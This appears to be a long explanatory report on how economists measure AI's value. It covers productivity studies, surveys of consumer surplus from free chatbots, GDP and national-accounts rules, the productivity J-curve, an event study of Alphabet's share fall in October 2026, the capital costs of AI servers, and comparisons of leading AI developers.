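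Anthropic's Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory got an even higher figure in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They used the company's Claude model to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. These estimates implied time savings of about 80% per task, enough to raise growth in American labour productivity by 1.8 percentage points a year if AI spread through the economy over ten years. Labour productivity usually rises by more than TFP because firms also invest in more equipment. The estimate leaves out time people spend checking or fixing Claude's work after the conversation. It therefore has the same weakness as the British surveys, except that Claude estimated the time saved.

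Other critics object that Acemoglu's headline number leaves out the new products and occupations AI could create and the scientific research it could speed up. He replies that new tasks may take a long time to appear and that some of them, such as manipulating people online, could be harmful. The Danish results show that new tasks appear quickly, but many of them consist of supervising the AI, which is a cost of using it.

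The theorem is also exact only for small changes. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) that large improvements can have very different effects, depending on how easily one activity can replace another. If a project needs both emails and meetings, cutting the time spent on email to almost nothing won't speed the project up much once meetings are the bottleneck. The formula overstates the gain in that case, but understates it if firms can switch a lot of work to the activities that AI has sped up.

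Acemoglu's inputs are also getting old. His 27% comes from experiments with models from 2022 or earlier, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images) rather than language models. Newer models can do longer and harder tasks, which should raise both numbers. The trials of office software suggest that the formula should also include the share of saved time that becomes useful output, which nobody has yet measured well.

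## What is free AI worth to its users, and how much of that enters GDP?

Economists can value an hour saved at work at the wage an employer pays for it. People who use a free chatbot to plan a holiday, or read the AI summary above their search results, earn no wage for that time and pay nothing for the AI. To estimate their consumer surplus, economists have to ask them what the AI is worth to them.

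### Paying people to give something up

For free products, economists usually measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give a product up for a stated time. They do so because asking people how much they would pay works badly. People are not used to naming prices for free things, and some name a low price to hide how much they care. They also tend to want more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

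In the simplest choice experiment, researchers offer each person a randomly chosen amount, such as $50, to go without a product for a month, and the person accepts or refuses. With enough answers, the researchers can see how the share of people who refuse falls as the offer rises, without asking anyone to name a price.

Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, tested the method on 2,885 American Facebook users. They offered between $1 and $1,000 for a month without Facebook. To make people take the offer seriously, they carried out the choice of one person in every 200, paying only if that person stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted $48 in 2016 (95% confidence interval $32 to $72) and $38 in 2017 ($27 to $52). The intervals overlap, and the drop could easily have been chance.

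### How researchers reach $172 billion

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same design for AI, but without carrying out anyone's choice. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools "like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month, in return for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

share of users who refuse = 1 ÷ (1 + (offer ÷ median)^β)

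The median is the offer that half of users would refuse, and β sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The mean is the area under the curve between $0 and $500, which is roughly the sum of the shares of users who would refuse $1, $2, and so on up to $500. Someone who refuses every offer up to $30 is counted in the first 30 shares, and so adds $30 to the total for all users.

The yearly surplus is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. The number of users comes from a separate survey of how many Americans use generative AI, applied to adults aged 18 to 64.

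| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 2,000 |
| Mean value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Mean × users × 12 | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Median × users × 12 | $4 billion | $16 billion |

The paper's text also gives medians of $2.27 for 2025 and $11.40 for 2026. Of the $56 billion increase, $31 billion comes from people valuing AI more, $19 billion from growth in the number of users, and the rest from the higher valuation applying to the new users too.

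An update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the annual total at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. Valuations had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth since then came from new users. If each user's valuation is $124.50 a month or less, a total of $183 billion a year requires at least 122 million users.

### Why use the mean?

The total based on the median is less than a tenth of the total based on the mean. Economists use the mean because a total is a sum over everyone. Suppose nine of a free tool's ten users would each give it up for $5 a month, and the tenth would want $500. Together they would need $545 a month, which is ten times the mean of $54.50. Ten times the median is only $50. The median describes a typical user well, but it is a poor guide to the total when a few people value the tool far more than everyone else.

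The mean is much harder to measure, because it depends on how the users who value free AI most respond to the largest offers. The published mean and median imply a β of about 0.41, which is enough to redraw the curve and see how the mean changes if the researchers count values up to a different limit.

| Highest monthly value counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $39 | $53 billion |
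| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (the published estimate) | $125 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |

Almost half of the published mean comes from the part of the curve above $200. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their limit conservative because 12% of people refused even $500. But the redrawn curve puts that share at about 18%, so the fitted curve may give too much weight to the users who value AI most. Any of the four limits is defensible, and the choice among them changes the estimate more than a year of growth in AI use did.

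The claim that users get most of the benefit from AI also depends on using the mean rather than the median. The paper compares its mean-based total of $172 billion with about $14 billion of consumer revenue worldwide, which would give users more than 90% of the combined value. With the median-based total of $16 billion, users and companies would get roughly equal amounts.

### Other reasons for doubt

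Nobody in the AI surveys had to go without AI, so people could answer carelessly. Researchers often find that people overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical. With Facebook, people understated its value instead. Collis reports in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that valuations were 3.5 times higher when the offers were real. If the same ratio held for AI, the total would be about $600 billion, but there is no particular reason to think it would.

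The results also vary between surveys. A small survey of 502 people in December 2024 found a median of 52 cents, while Collis describes a larger survey from around the same time with a median of about $3 and a mean of $98. Multiplying that mean by 82 million users and 12 months gives roughly the $97 billion that Collis and Brynjolfsson announced in a Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The July 2025 survey found the same mean of $98. The growth since 2024 may be real, but a method that puts the 2024 median at either 52 cents or $3 can't track small changes.

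People who join online survey panels are probably keener on AI than average. About a quarter of the AI users surveyed in March 2026 had a paid subscription, which would be about 14% of American adults. But *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined the card payments of 174 million consumers and found that only 2.9% were paying for one of the four largest services in April 2026. Part of the gap arises because the survey also counted subscriptions that employers paid for and services from smaller companies. The rest suggests that the survey reached too many heavy users, which matters because frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much people valued AI.

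Few people subscribe to AI services, but users who don't may still value AI highly, because a subscription only buys a better version of something they can have for free. Someone may refuse to pay $20 for the upgrade and still want $100 to give up AI. Egan and colleagues found that consumers are very sensitive to price and increasingly treat the services as interchangeable. They expect this to stop companies from raising prices much, which would leave a large share of the surplus with users.

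Nearly half of those surveyed in 2026 used AI for work. If they would want $200 to give it up because they would fall behind at their jobs, some of that value is the time savings that productivity studies measure, so the two estimates shouldn't be added together. The blogger stevenc81 argues in *What AI Is Actually Worth* for excluding work use and prefers a total of about $25 billion.

### AI inside search and social media

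These estimates mostly cover chatbots. The questionnaire also counted AI features in other software, giving Microsoft Copilot as the example, but it did not mention search summaries or social media feeds, so the total may leave out much of their value.

Researchers have valued whole services that contain AI. The median user would want $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 to give up email and $3,648 to give up digital maps, according to Church's report on research that MIT economists and a colleague published in 2019. The median for AI chatbots is $11.48 a month, or $138 a year. The search figure is older than ChatGPT, and people who can ask a chatbot instead would probably accept much less to give up search now.

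None of these figures measures the value of the AI alone. When people imagine losing search engines, they imagine losing the index of the web as well as the summaries, and the $38 to $48 a month for Facebook covers friends' photos as well as the AI that ranks them. People who have never seen a service without its AI cannot easily value the AI separately.

An experiment can remove the AI and leave the rest of the service in place. Agarwal and Sen did this in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), with 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other results up to fill the gap. In both this group and the control group, over 95% of participants did not notice a change or were unsure.

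On searches that would have had a summary, people without the summaries clicked through to other websites 0.61 times per search, compared with 0.38 for people who still had them. But both groups gave the same ratings, around 4 out of 5, for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. People without the summaries also didn't search significantly less, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of a fifth.

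AI Overviews may be worth something to users despite the equal ratings, because a five-point scale won't register a few saved seconds, which could still add up. Over the two weeks, people with the summaries each made about 7.6 fewer visits to other websites, or about 200 a year. If each avoided visit saves 30 seconds and people value their time at $20 an hour, the summaries are worth about $33 a year per person, before subtracting the time spent reading them. That is a guess about one feature on desktop computers, but it is far below both the mean for chatbots of about $1,500 a year and the median of $138.

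Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Many dropped out or found ways around the extension, and those who stayed rated their experience at about 3 out of 5. People who choose when to use AI Mode probably like it much better than people who have to use it for every search, even to look up a shop's opening hours.

The standard method also can't produce a negative value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume in the Facebook study that nobody is worse off for having a product, because people would stop using something they disliked. This is reasonable for a chatbot that people choose to open, but much less so for AI that a company puts into a service people need. For example, a customer might pay to be rid of a bank's chatbot that can't answer their question. In *Why Digital Technologies Make Life More Complicated*, Coyle (2024) argues that companies have used generative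 AI and other digital technologies to pass work from their staff to their customers, and that there is very little evidence of benefit to consumers.

### Four routes into GDP

GDP adds up what households, businesses and governments spend on final products, plus exports and minus imports. Statisticians do not separately count intermediate inputs, which are products that a business buys and uses up in making something else, because their cost is already part of the price of the final product.

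Suppose a company runs a free search engine and sells a photo-editing app to households. This year it builds an AI model and adds it to both. The table assumes that households don't cut their other spending.

| Route | What happens | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Shops pay $50 million more for search advertisements and sell no more than before | None |
| AI built for the company's own use | Building the model costs $30 million | +$30 million of investment |
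| Better quality | Households pay $120 million a year for the app instead of $100 million | +$20 million in money terms; after inflation, it depends on the price index |
| Free use | Households would need $400 million a year to give up the AI in the search engine | None |

The company's revenue rises by $70 million and its users gain hundreds of millions of dollars more, while GDP rises by $50 million. None of that $50 million comes from the search engine's revenue or from its users.

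Advertisements are an intermediate input, so in GDP the shops' lower profits cancel out the search company's extra $50 million. If better advertisements led households to spend more in total, the increase would appear in GDP as spending on goods such as shoes or furniture.

Some economists have proposed counting free media in GDP as something households buy with their attention, priced at the advertising revenue it earns. One such calculation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, raised estimated real GDP growth by only 0.019%. Advertising revenue is also a poor measure of what users gain, because advertisers pay for the size of an audience, not for how much its members benefit. In 2011, Google earned about $36 billion from advertising, and Hal Varian, its chief economist, estimated its consumer surplus at $65 billion to $150 billion.

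**AI built for a company's own use.** Software that a company writes for itself and uses for more than a year counts as investment. It has no sale price, so statisticians value it at what it cost to make, which is largely the wages of the people who wrote it. In the example, GDP rises by $30 million however much the model earns the company, because the figure, like DeepMind's fee, is based on the cost of the AI. The cost of running the model afterwards is an ordinary expense.

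**Better quality.** Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, so it depends on how statisticians interpret the app's higher price. If they count the extra $20 million as inflation, real spending on the app stays at $100 million. If they decide that it exactly pays for the AI, the quality-adjusted price is unchanged and real spending rises to $120 million. If similar apps with AI would have cost households $150 million last year, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 20% and real spending rises to $150 million.

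The same improvement in office software has less effect, because employers buy most of it and use it to produce other things. A free product gets no adjustment, because statisticians weight each item in a price index by how much people spend on it. A free search engine therefore has a weight of zero, however much it improves.

Free products can reduce GDP if they replace products people used to buy. Wikipedia replaced printed encyclopedias, which people paid for. Americans bought over 1.5 billion units of recorded music in 2008, compared with under 1 billion in 2004, but the industry's revenue fell by 40%. Someone who cancels a translation subscription because a free AI now does the job reduces GDP without being any worse off.

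### What statisticians do about AI

Countries compile GDP under a shared set of rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a new version in June 2025 (United Nations, *System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025). It is the first overhaul since 2008 (Klyuev and Tebrake, *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy*), and most countries will not apply it until around the end of the decade.

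The new SNA treats AI as a kind of software. Strassner, in *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, explains that AI gets its own line within the software total, so that countries can separate it from other programs when that is useful. The United Nations' examples of AI include personalised recommendations as well as text and image generation, so the definition covers the models used to select what people see in a shop or a social media feed. If countries fill in the new line, analysts will have a figure for investment in AI, though much of that figure will still measure cost.

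Data also becomes an asset. According to Singh (2025), the cost of collecting and storing information in digital form counts as investment if a company uses the information in production for more than a year. This matters for embedded AI because Google and Meta train their ranking models on enormous records of what people click. The rules treat the behaviour that the data describes as only an input, so a search company's spending on recording clicks will raise GDP, but the clicking itself doesn't count as production. To avoid double counting, the United Nations also advises statisticians to identify data separately and leave its value out of the cost of other products a company makes for itself.

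Some of this will be hard to measure because companies don't usually record what they spend on producing data. Statistics Canada has worked on estimates since 2019 and has had to revise its original method, according to *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (ISI World Statistics Congress, 2025).

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) already count software and research as investment, including work that companies do for themselves. Much of the cost of developing a model at Google or Microsoft should therefore already be in GDP, though not labelled as AI. The ONS and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics use hedonic methods in their price indices for smartphones and some other electronic goods. These methods work well when better products differ in measurable features such as memory or screen size. An AI assistant that improves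 every few months inside a subscription has far fewer such features.

Neither country adds the value of free digital services to its main GDP figure, and the new SNA does not call for it. Countries can instead publish such estimates in separate accounts alongside GDP. The ONS already does this for unpaid housework and childcare.

### The productivity J-curve

GDP also leaves out much of what companies spend on adapting to AI. When a company retrains staff or redesigns its work around a new technology, it is investing in something it will use for years. National accounts treat most of that effort as a running cost, so the work appears to have produced nothing. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how this makes productivity statistics too low at first and too high later.

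Suppose a company has 100 workers who produce 100 units. It then takes ten of them off normal work for a year to reorganise the business around AI. Once they are back, the 100 workers make 115 units, 5 of which are the return on the year of reorganising.

| | Before | Reorganising | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Investment that nobody measures | 0 | 10 | 0 |
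| Return on that investment | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Measured productivity per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Productivity with the investment included | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, although nothing has got worse, because statisticians miss the 10 units of investment. It later rises by 15%, more than the true improvement of 10%, because they also miss the extra capital the workers are using. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in a J shape.

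Figures from the World Intellectual Property Organization suggest that companies are making many investments of this kind. Channels TV's *AI Boom Drives Intangible Investment to Record Level* (2026) reports that investment in organisational capital (which includes better ways of working), which GDP doesn't count, grew by 4.9% a year after inflation between 2013 and 2023. Investment in software and databases, which GDP does count, grew by 7.3% a year. These figures show that the uncounted investment is large enough to matter, but not how much of it is due to AI, since most of that decade came before generative AI.

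Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on American productivity was still small in mid-2026, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that new general-purpose technologies usually bring investment and adoption first and measurable productivity gains later.

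The J-curve predicts a small effect in the early years, but a technology with little economic value would also produce one. One way to test the theory is to see whether the companies that spent most on reorganising later show the largest gains. The research on European firms described earlier modestly supports it, since it found larger effects where firms spent more on software and training. If measured productivity still hasn't risen several years from now, the J-curve will be a poor explanation for the small effect.

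### Is GDP to blame?

Correcting GDP for the J-curve, which concerns investment, would not count the value households get from free AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and others have proposed GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which adds the consumer surplus from new and free products to GDP. They treat a free product that didn't exist last year as if its price had fallen to zero from the level at which nobody would have bought it. Collis reports that including Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from 2004 to 2017.

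The surveys above allow a rough version of the sum for AI. Consumer surplus rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, about 0.2% of a $30 trillion economy (Axios, 2026), so including AI chatbots would have raised growth by about 0.2 percentage points. The total based on the median rose by only $12 billion, or 0.04% of GDP, between July 2025 and March 2026.

Supporters of GDP-B point out that politicians and journalists treat GDP as a measure of well-being, although Simon Kuznets, who developed the first American national income accounts, warned against this in 1934. If a free product replaces a paid one, GDP can fall while people become better off, so a government that relies on GDP could mistake an improvement for a decline. Supporters also think online surveys are now cheap enough to correct this mistake.

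Critics reply that GDP is meant to measure production and does so reasonably well. Finance ministries use it to forecast tax revenue, and central banks use it to judge whether spending is growing too fast. Consumer surplus helps with neither, because it can't be taxed or used to repay debt. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, objects to GDP-B for a different reason. Every product has some consumer surplus, and adding it only for a few popular digital products will make growth look faster, because this leaves out products that people have come to value less. Surveying people about everything they buy would be a far bigger job than compiling the consumer price index.

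GDP leaves out users' gains from everything, including products they pay for. Someone who buys a $10 cinema ticket but would have paid $15 gains $5, and GDP counts only the $10. A free product differs only because it has no price to count. The usual explanation of why AI's value is missing therefore applies to paid products too. Collis and Brynjolfsson gave that explanation in the Wall Street Journal, where they wrote that the $97 billion is absent from GDP because most of the benefit goes to users and not to companies.

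Leaving the benefits of free products out of GDP doesn't explain much of the slowdown in productivity growth before generative AI either. American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that statisticians probably missed similar benefits in the earlier period too.

The critics are right about free use, which GDP leaves out on purpose, but their case is weaker on the other routes. GDP is supposed to include investment and to separate better quality from higher prices, so it is wrong by its own definition if statisticians miss a company's spending on adapting to AI or record an improved app as inflation. Collis would publish several measures side by side instead of replacing GDP with a new total. This avoids most of the critics' objections and keeps the uncertainty of a $500 survey question out of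 the figures that governments use to set budgets.

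## What do share prices and capital spending imply?

GDP can deliberately leave out free use, but investors and managers have to estimate what AI will earn because they lose money if they are wrong. A share price reflects the profits investors expect from a company, and an order for servers reflects what its managers expect the servers to earn. Analysts can use either to estimate what AI is worth to the company, though not to its users.

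### How an event study works

An event study estimates what a piece of news is worth to a company's owners from the movement of its share price when the news comes out. The price already includes whatever investors expected, so only a surprise should move it. Shares also rise and fall with the rest of the market, and the analyst removes that part before crediting the remainder to the news:

predicted return = α + β × market return

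abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

value of the news = abnormal return × market value before the news

Here α is the share's average daily drift, which is close to zero, and β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a β of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. The analyst estimates both from daily prices over the months before the news, and uses the same months to measure how much the abnormal return varies on ordinary days. This variation serves the same purpose as the standard error in an experiment. If the abnormal return is usually within 2% either way, chance could easily explain a fall of 1% but not one of 12%.

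### Alphabet on 29 October 2026

Alphabet published its third-quarter results after the market closed on 28 October and told investors that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search. The next day its Class A shares closed at $283.82, down 12.6%, which Rijo describes as the steepest one-day fall since Google went public in 2004. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.3%. With α at zero and an assumed β of 1.2, the expected drop in Alphabet's shares was about 0.4%, so the abnormal return was about −12.2%.

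EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) puts Alphabet's market value before the fall at $3.97 trillion, so shareholders lost about $485 billion on the news. Press reports of the loss range from Rijo's $482 billion to more than $500 billion, without adjusting for market-wide movements.

The calculation is flawed because Alphabet is part of the index. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that four out of five S&P 500 stocks rose and that the index would have risen without Alphabet. If Alphabet made up 6% of the index, the other companies gained about 0.5% on average. A β of 1.2 then predicts a 0.6% rise for Alphabet, which makes the abnormal return −13.2% and the loss about $520 billion.

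Comparing Alphabet with other technology companies would have the opposite problem. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) reports that the day's losses were concentrated in technology and that the chip company Marvell fell 13%. If Alphabet's results pulled some of those shares down, subtracting their fall would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

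### Why the fall is not the price of AI in search

These corrections matter little beside the problem of deciding which news investors were reacting to. AI Mode was one item among many.

| News | Reported for July–September 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google advertising revenue | $82.0 billion | $83.4 billion forecast by analysts |
| Earnings per share | $2.12 | About $3.01 forecast |
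| Gains or losses on shares in other companies | Loss of $8.66 billion | Gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$5.9 billion in the previous quarter |
| Capital spending | $51.4 billion, with a significant rise planned for 2027 | $42.3 billion of cash from operations |
| Google Cloud revenue | Up 103% | Up 82% in the previous quarter |
| AI Mode | Earns less per query than ordinary search | No figure given |

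Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus its spending on property and equipment, turned negative in the second quarter for the first time in at least a decade, according to The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026). The earnings forecast comes from TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Xinhua attributes most of the fall in net income to the investment losses, which are unrelated to search. Operating profit, which excludes those losses, rose 30% to $40.6 billion.

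By a rough calculation, AI Mode could account for less than a third of the fall in Alphabet's market value. Advertising revenue was $1.4 billion below forecast, or $5.6 billion over a year. The calculation assumes that AI Mode caused the entire shortfall, that the shortfall is permanent, and that every lost dollar of revenue is a lost dollar of profit. Before the fall, Alphabet's market value was about 24.5 times its annualised operating profit. At that multiple, a lasting loss of $5.6 billion a year would reduce its market value by about $137 billion. These assumptions are generous to the AI Mode explanation, since Google named currency as a larger cause of the slowdown.

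For AI Mode to explain the whole $485 billion, investors would have to expect it to cost Alphabet almost $20 billion a year, or 8% of Search revenue. They may have expected a loss that large if they took the remark to mean that AI answers would replace more ordinary searches every year, so that a small loss now would grow into a large one.

But the same fall is just as consistent with investors being unconcerned about AI Mode and worried about spending. Rijo found $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing. If investors had decided on 29 October that each of those dollars would buy only 50 cents of value, the loss would be $462 billion, nearly the whole fall. That example is extreme, because the commitments include video rights as well as chips and electricity, and investors already knew about many of them. We can't tell from one share price which explanation is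 right, or whether both are partly right.

Alphabet's previous results provide a partial check because revenue did not disappoint investors. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reports that second-quarter revenue beat forecasts by 2.2%, but the company raised its spending forecast and the shares fell. FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, an automated digest of company results, puts the fall at 6.9%, or 5.7% after allowing for the market. If investors disliked October's spending news about as much, it accounts for 5.7 of the 12.2 points, and everything else, including AI Mode, accounts for the other 6.5. But July's results also contained good news, so the spending news alone may have lowered the share price by more than 5.7%.

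Prices minute by minute might narrow things down further. Philipp Schindler discussed AI Mode on the earnings call, after the results were out, so any fall before he spoke must have had another cause. (Traders could have guessed at the problem from the Search figures, however, and the company's spending plans also came up that evening.)

Even a clean event study would measure a change in investors' expectations, not the value of the AI. Suppose investors thought AI in Search was worth $600 billion to Alphabet before the call and $400 billion after it. Alphabet's market value would fall by $200 billion, which could be misread as the AI destroying value, although investors still thought it was worth $400 billion.

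### Comparing exposed companies with the rest

Studying many companies at once partly solves this problem, because news about any one of them tends to average out. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert, Miao Ben Zhang and Bledi Taska did this for the release of ChatGPT in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023). They scored occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then used workforce data to calculate each American company's exposure. They compared the returns on a portfolio of the most exposed companies with those on a portfolio of the least exposed.

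In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the exposed companies' shares returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than the others. Over ten trading days that compounds to about 4%, or $2 billion for a company worth $50 billion.

The comparison removes anything that affected all companies equally, including any gain from AI that they all shared, but not other differences between the two groups. Exposed companies employ more programmers and analysts and fewer cooks and drivers, so the American inflation figures and interest-rate decision that came out during those two weeks may have affected them differently. The exposure score is also based on what a company's staff do, so it reflects AI's value as an office tool more than its value inside a product. A company such as Google could gain or lose far more through its products than through AI's effect on its employees'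 work.

Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues studied a loss of access to ChatGPT in *The Impact of Generative AI on Information Processing* (2025). Italy's data protection authority blocked the service at the end of March 2023, and it returned about four weeks later. During the ban, shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than those of less exposed ones.

Taking AI away comes closer to the counterfactual than releasing it does, but a month without a chatbot is too short to explain a 9% fall in value. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, one month's profit is about 0.6% of its value, so losing all of it would explain only a fifteenth of the fall. Investors must have feared a much longer ban or stricter regulation in general, or the exposed companies were doing badly for some other reason. The result is better evidence that investors thought AI mattered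 to these companies than of how much it was worth.

### What a server has to earn

Capital spending gives a different kind of evidence, because managers put money behind their expectations. A company that buys a server ties up money that could have earned a return elsewhere, and the server loses value each year as it ages. Economists since Dale Jorgenson in the 1960s have combined the two into a yearly cost of using capital:

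yearly cost = capital × (required return + depreciation rate)

If a company buys $100 billion of servers that lose 20% of their value each year, and it needs a 10% annual return, the servers must earn $30 billion in the first year. They are then worth $80 billion, so they must earn $24 billion in the second year, $19.2 billion in the third, and so on. Discounted at 10%, these earnings add up to the $100 billion purchase price. A company that expected to earn less would do better not to buy the servers. These earnings are what remains after electricity and staff costs, so the revenue needed is higher.

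Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 therefore has to bring in about $15.4 billion in its first year. In July the company expected to spend $195–205 billion in 2026, and $200 billion of spending would have to bring in $60 billion in its first year. Some of the equipment serves cloud customers, whose payments are visible in the accounts. If half of it serves Google's own products, such as Search, YouTube and the Gemini app, those products have to earn an extra $30 billion in a year to justify one year's purchases, or about 8% of Google Services' annualised revenue.

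The required earnings also grow as spending continues. If Alphabet spent $200 billion a year for three years, the equipment would be worth $488 billion after depreciation, and the half serving its own products would have to earn $73 billion a year.

Like DeepMind's fee, this is a floor on the value that managers expect. It also covers computing that DeepMind's accounts may leave out. A sensible company keeps buying servers until the last one only just pays for itself, so the others should earn more than they cost. Part of what they earn may be defensive value.

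### How far can spending be trusted?

Managers may be wrong. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers would need for years, and the same formula would have given a high value for that fibre. Managers may also care about things other than profit, and at Alphabet other shareholders can't easily stop them because the founders hold about half of the votes.

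Investors' reactions suggest that they doubt the managers' expectations. If they believed that each new server would at least pay for itself, a plan to buy more should leave the share price unchanged or raise it. In July Alphabet raised the middle of its spending forecast by $15 billion, and the abnormal fall of 5.7% in its share price would be about $226 billion at October's market value. Even if the extra $15 billion were entirely wasted, the loss would be less than a tenth of that. If spending was what worried investors, they must have been revising their view of many years of it.

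Others argue that AI companies buy servers mainly because they fear falling behind. Pichai told investors in 2024 that the danger of investing too little was much greater than that of investing too much. This objection is weaker for estimating what AI is worth to one company, since spending $30 billion a year to avoid losing $40 billion to a rival is a good investment. It is stronger for the industry as a whole, where much of that defensive value cancels out.

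The depreciation rate is also in dispute. Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six in 2023, which cut that year's depreciation expense by $3.9 billion. In 2025, Amazon shortened the life of some of its equipment from six years to five because AI was developing quickly. The investor Michael Burry argued that year that two or three years was more realistic and that the big technology companies were overstating their profits. Google's Amin Vahdat has said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips are still fully used, which supports a longer life, at least while computing capacity is scarce. The table shows what $200 billion of spending would have to earn from Google's own products in its first year, with a 10% required return.

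| Life of the equipment | A quarter serves own products | Half | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $13 billion | $27 billion | $40 billion |
| Five years | $15 billion | $30 billion | $45 billion |
| Three years | $22 billion | $43 billion | $65 billion |

Not all of the money buys servers. If 40% went to buildings and power equipment that lose only 5% of their value a year, the yearly cost on the five-year assumption would drop from 30% to 24% of the total, and the middle figure would drop from $30 billion to $24 billion.

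The share of the equipment that serves Google's own products matters even more than the equipment's life, and Alphabet doesn't publish it. Based on token counts from May, it is about three-quarters, but those counts omit customers who rent Google's chips to run their own models, and Cloud revenue has been growing about nine times as fast as Google Services'. Some of the equipment also trains models used by both Google's own products and its Cloud business, so any split would depend on an accounting rule. Capital spending also excludes rented capacity. According to Rijo, Alphabet has signed leases worth $130.5 billion for data centres and energy that begin later, which will increase the amount the AI has to earn.

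## How does the unmeasured value distort the picture of who is ahead in AI?

Because company accounts rarely show what embedded AI earns, ranking companies by AI revenue favours those that sell AI and little else. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI had $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Microsoft's latest AI revenue figure, for January to March, works out at about $9.3 billion. Google, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, publish no comparable figures.

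Other measures put the companies in a different order. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates developers' computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. Cash from operations is the money a business brings in before it buys buildings and equipment. Microsoft's figure comes from 杨's *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (2026). Meta's is the sum of the $34.91 billion of capital spending that EconoTimes reported and the free cash flow of −$2.12 billion in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). The user totals come from the companies, except the total for ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, which comes from Caixin Global (2025).

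| Developer | AI revenue, July–September 2026 | Computing capacity, December 2025 | Users of its AI | Cash from operations, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion (1st) | 1.19 million (3rd) | Missing | Missing; operating loss of $0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion (2nd) | 1.74 million (1st) | 1.2 billion a week, September 2026 (1st) | Missing; adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion |
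| Microsoft | About $9.3 billion, January–March (3rd) | Missing | 150 million a month, October 2025 (5th) | $58 billion (1st) |
| Google | Missing | 1.58 million (2nd) | 1 billion, Gemini app, October 2026 (joint 2nd) | $42.3 billion (2nd) |
| Meta | Missing | 1.00 million (4th) | 1 billion a month, May 2025 (joint 2nd) | About $33 billion (3rd) |
| ByteDance | Missing | Missing | 172 million a month, December 2025 (4th) | Missing |

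Microsoft, Google and Meta together generated about $133 billion of cash in the quarter, while the two companies with the most AI revenue both lost money. In estimates that are now a year old, OpenAI had the most computing capacity and Anthropic the third most. Since then, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

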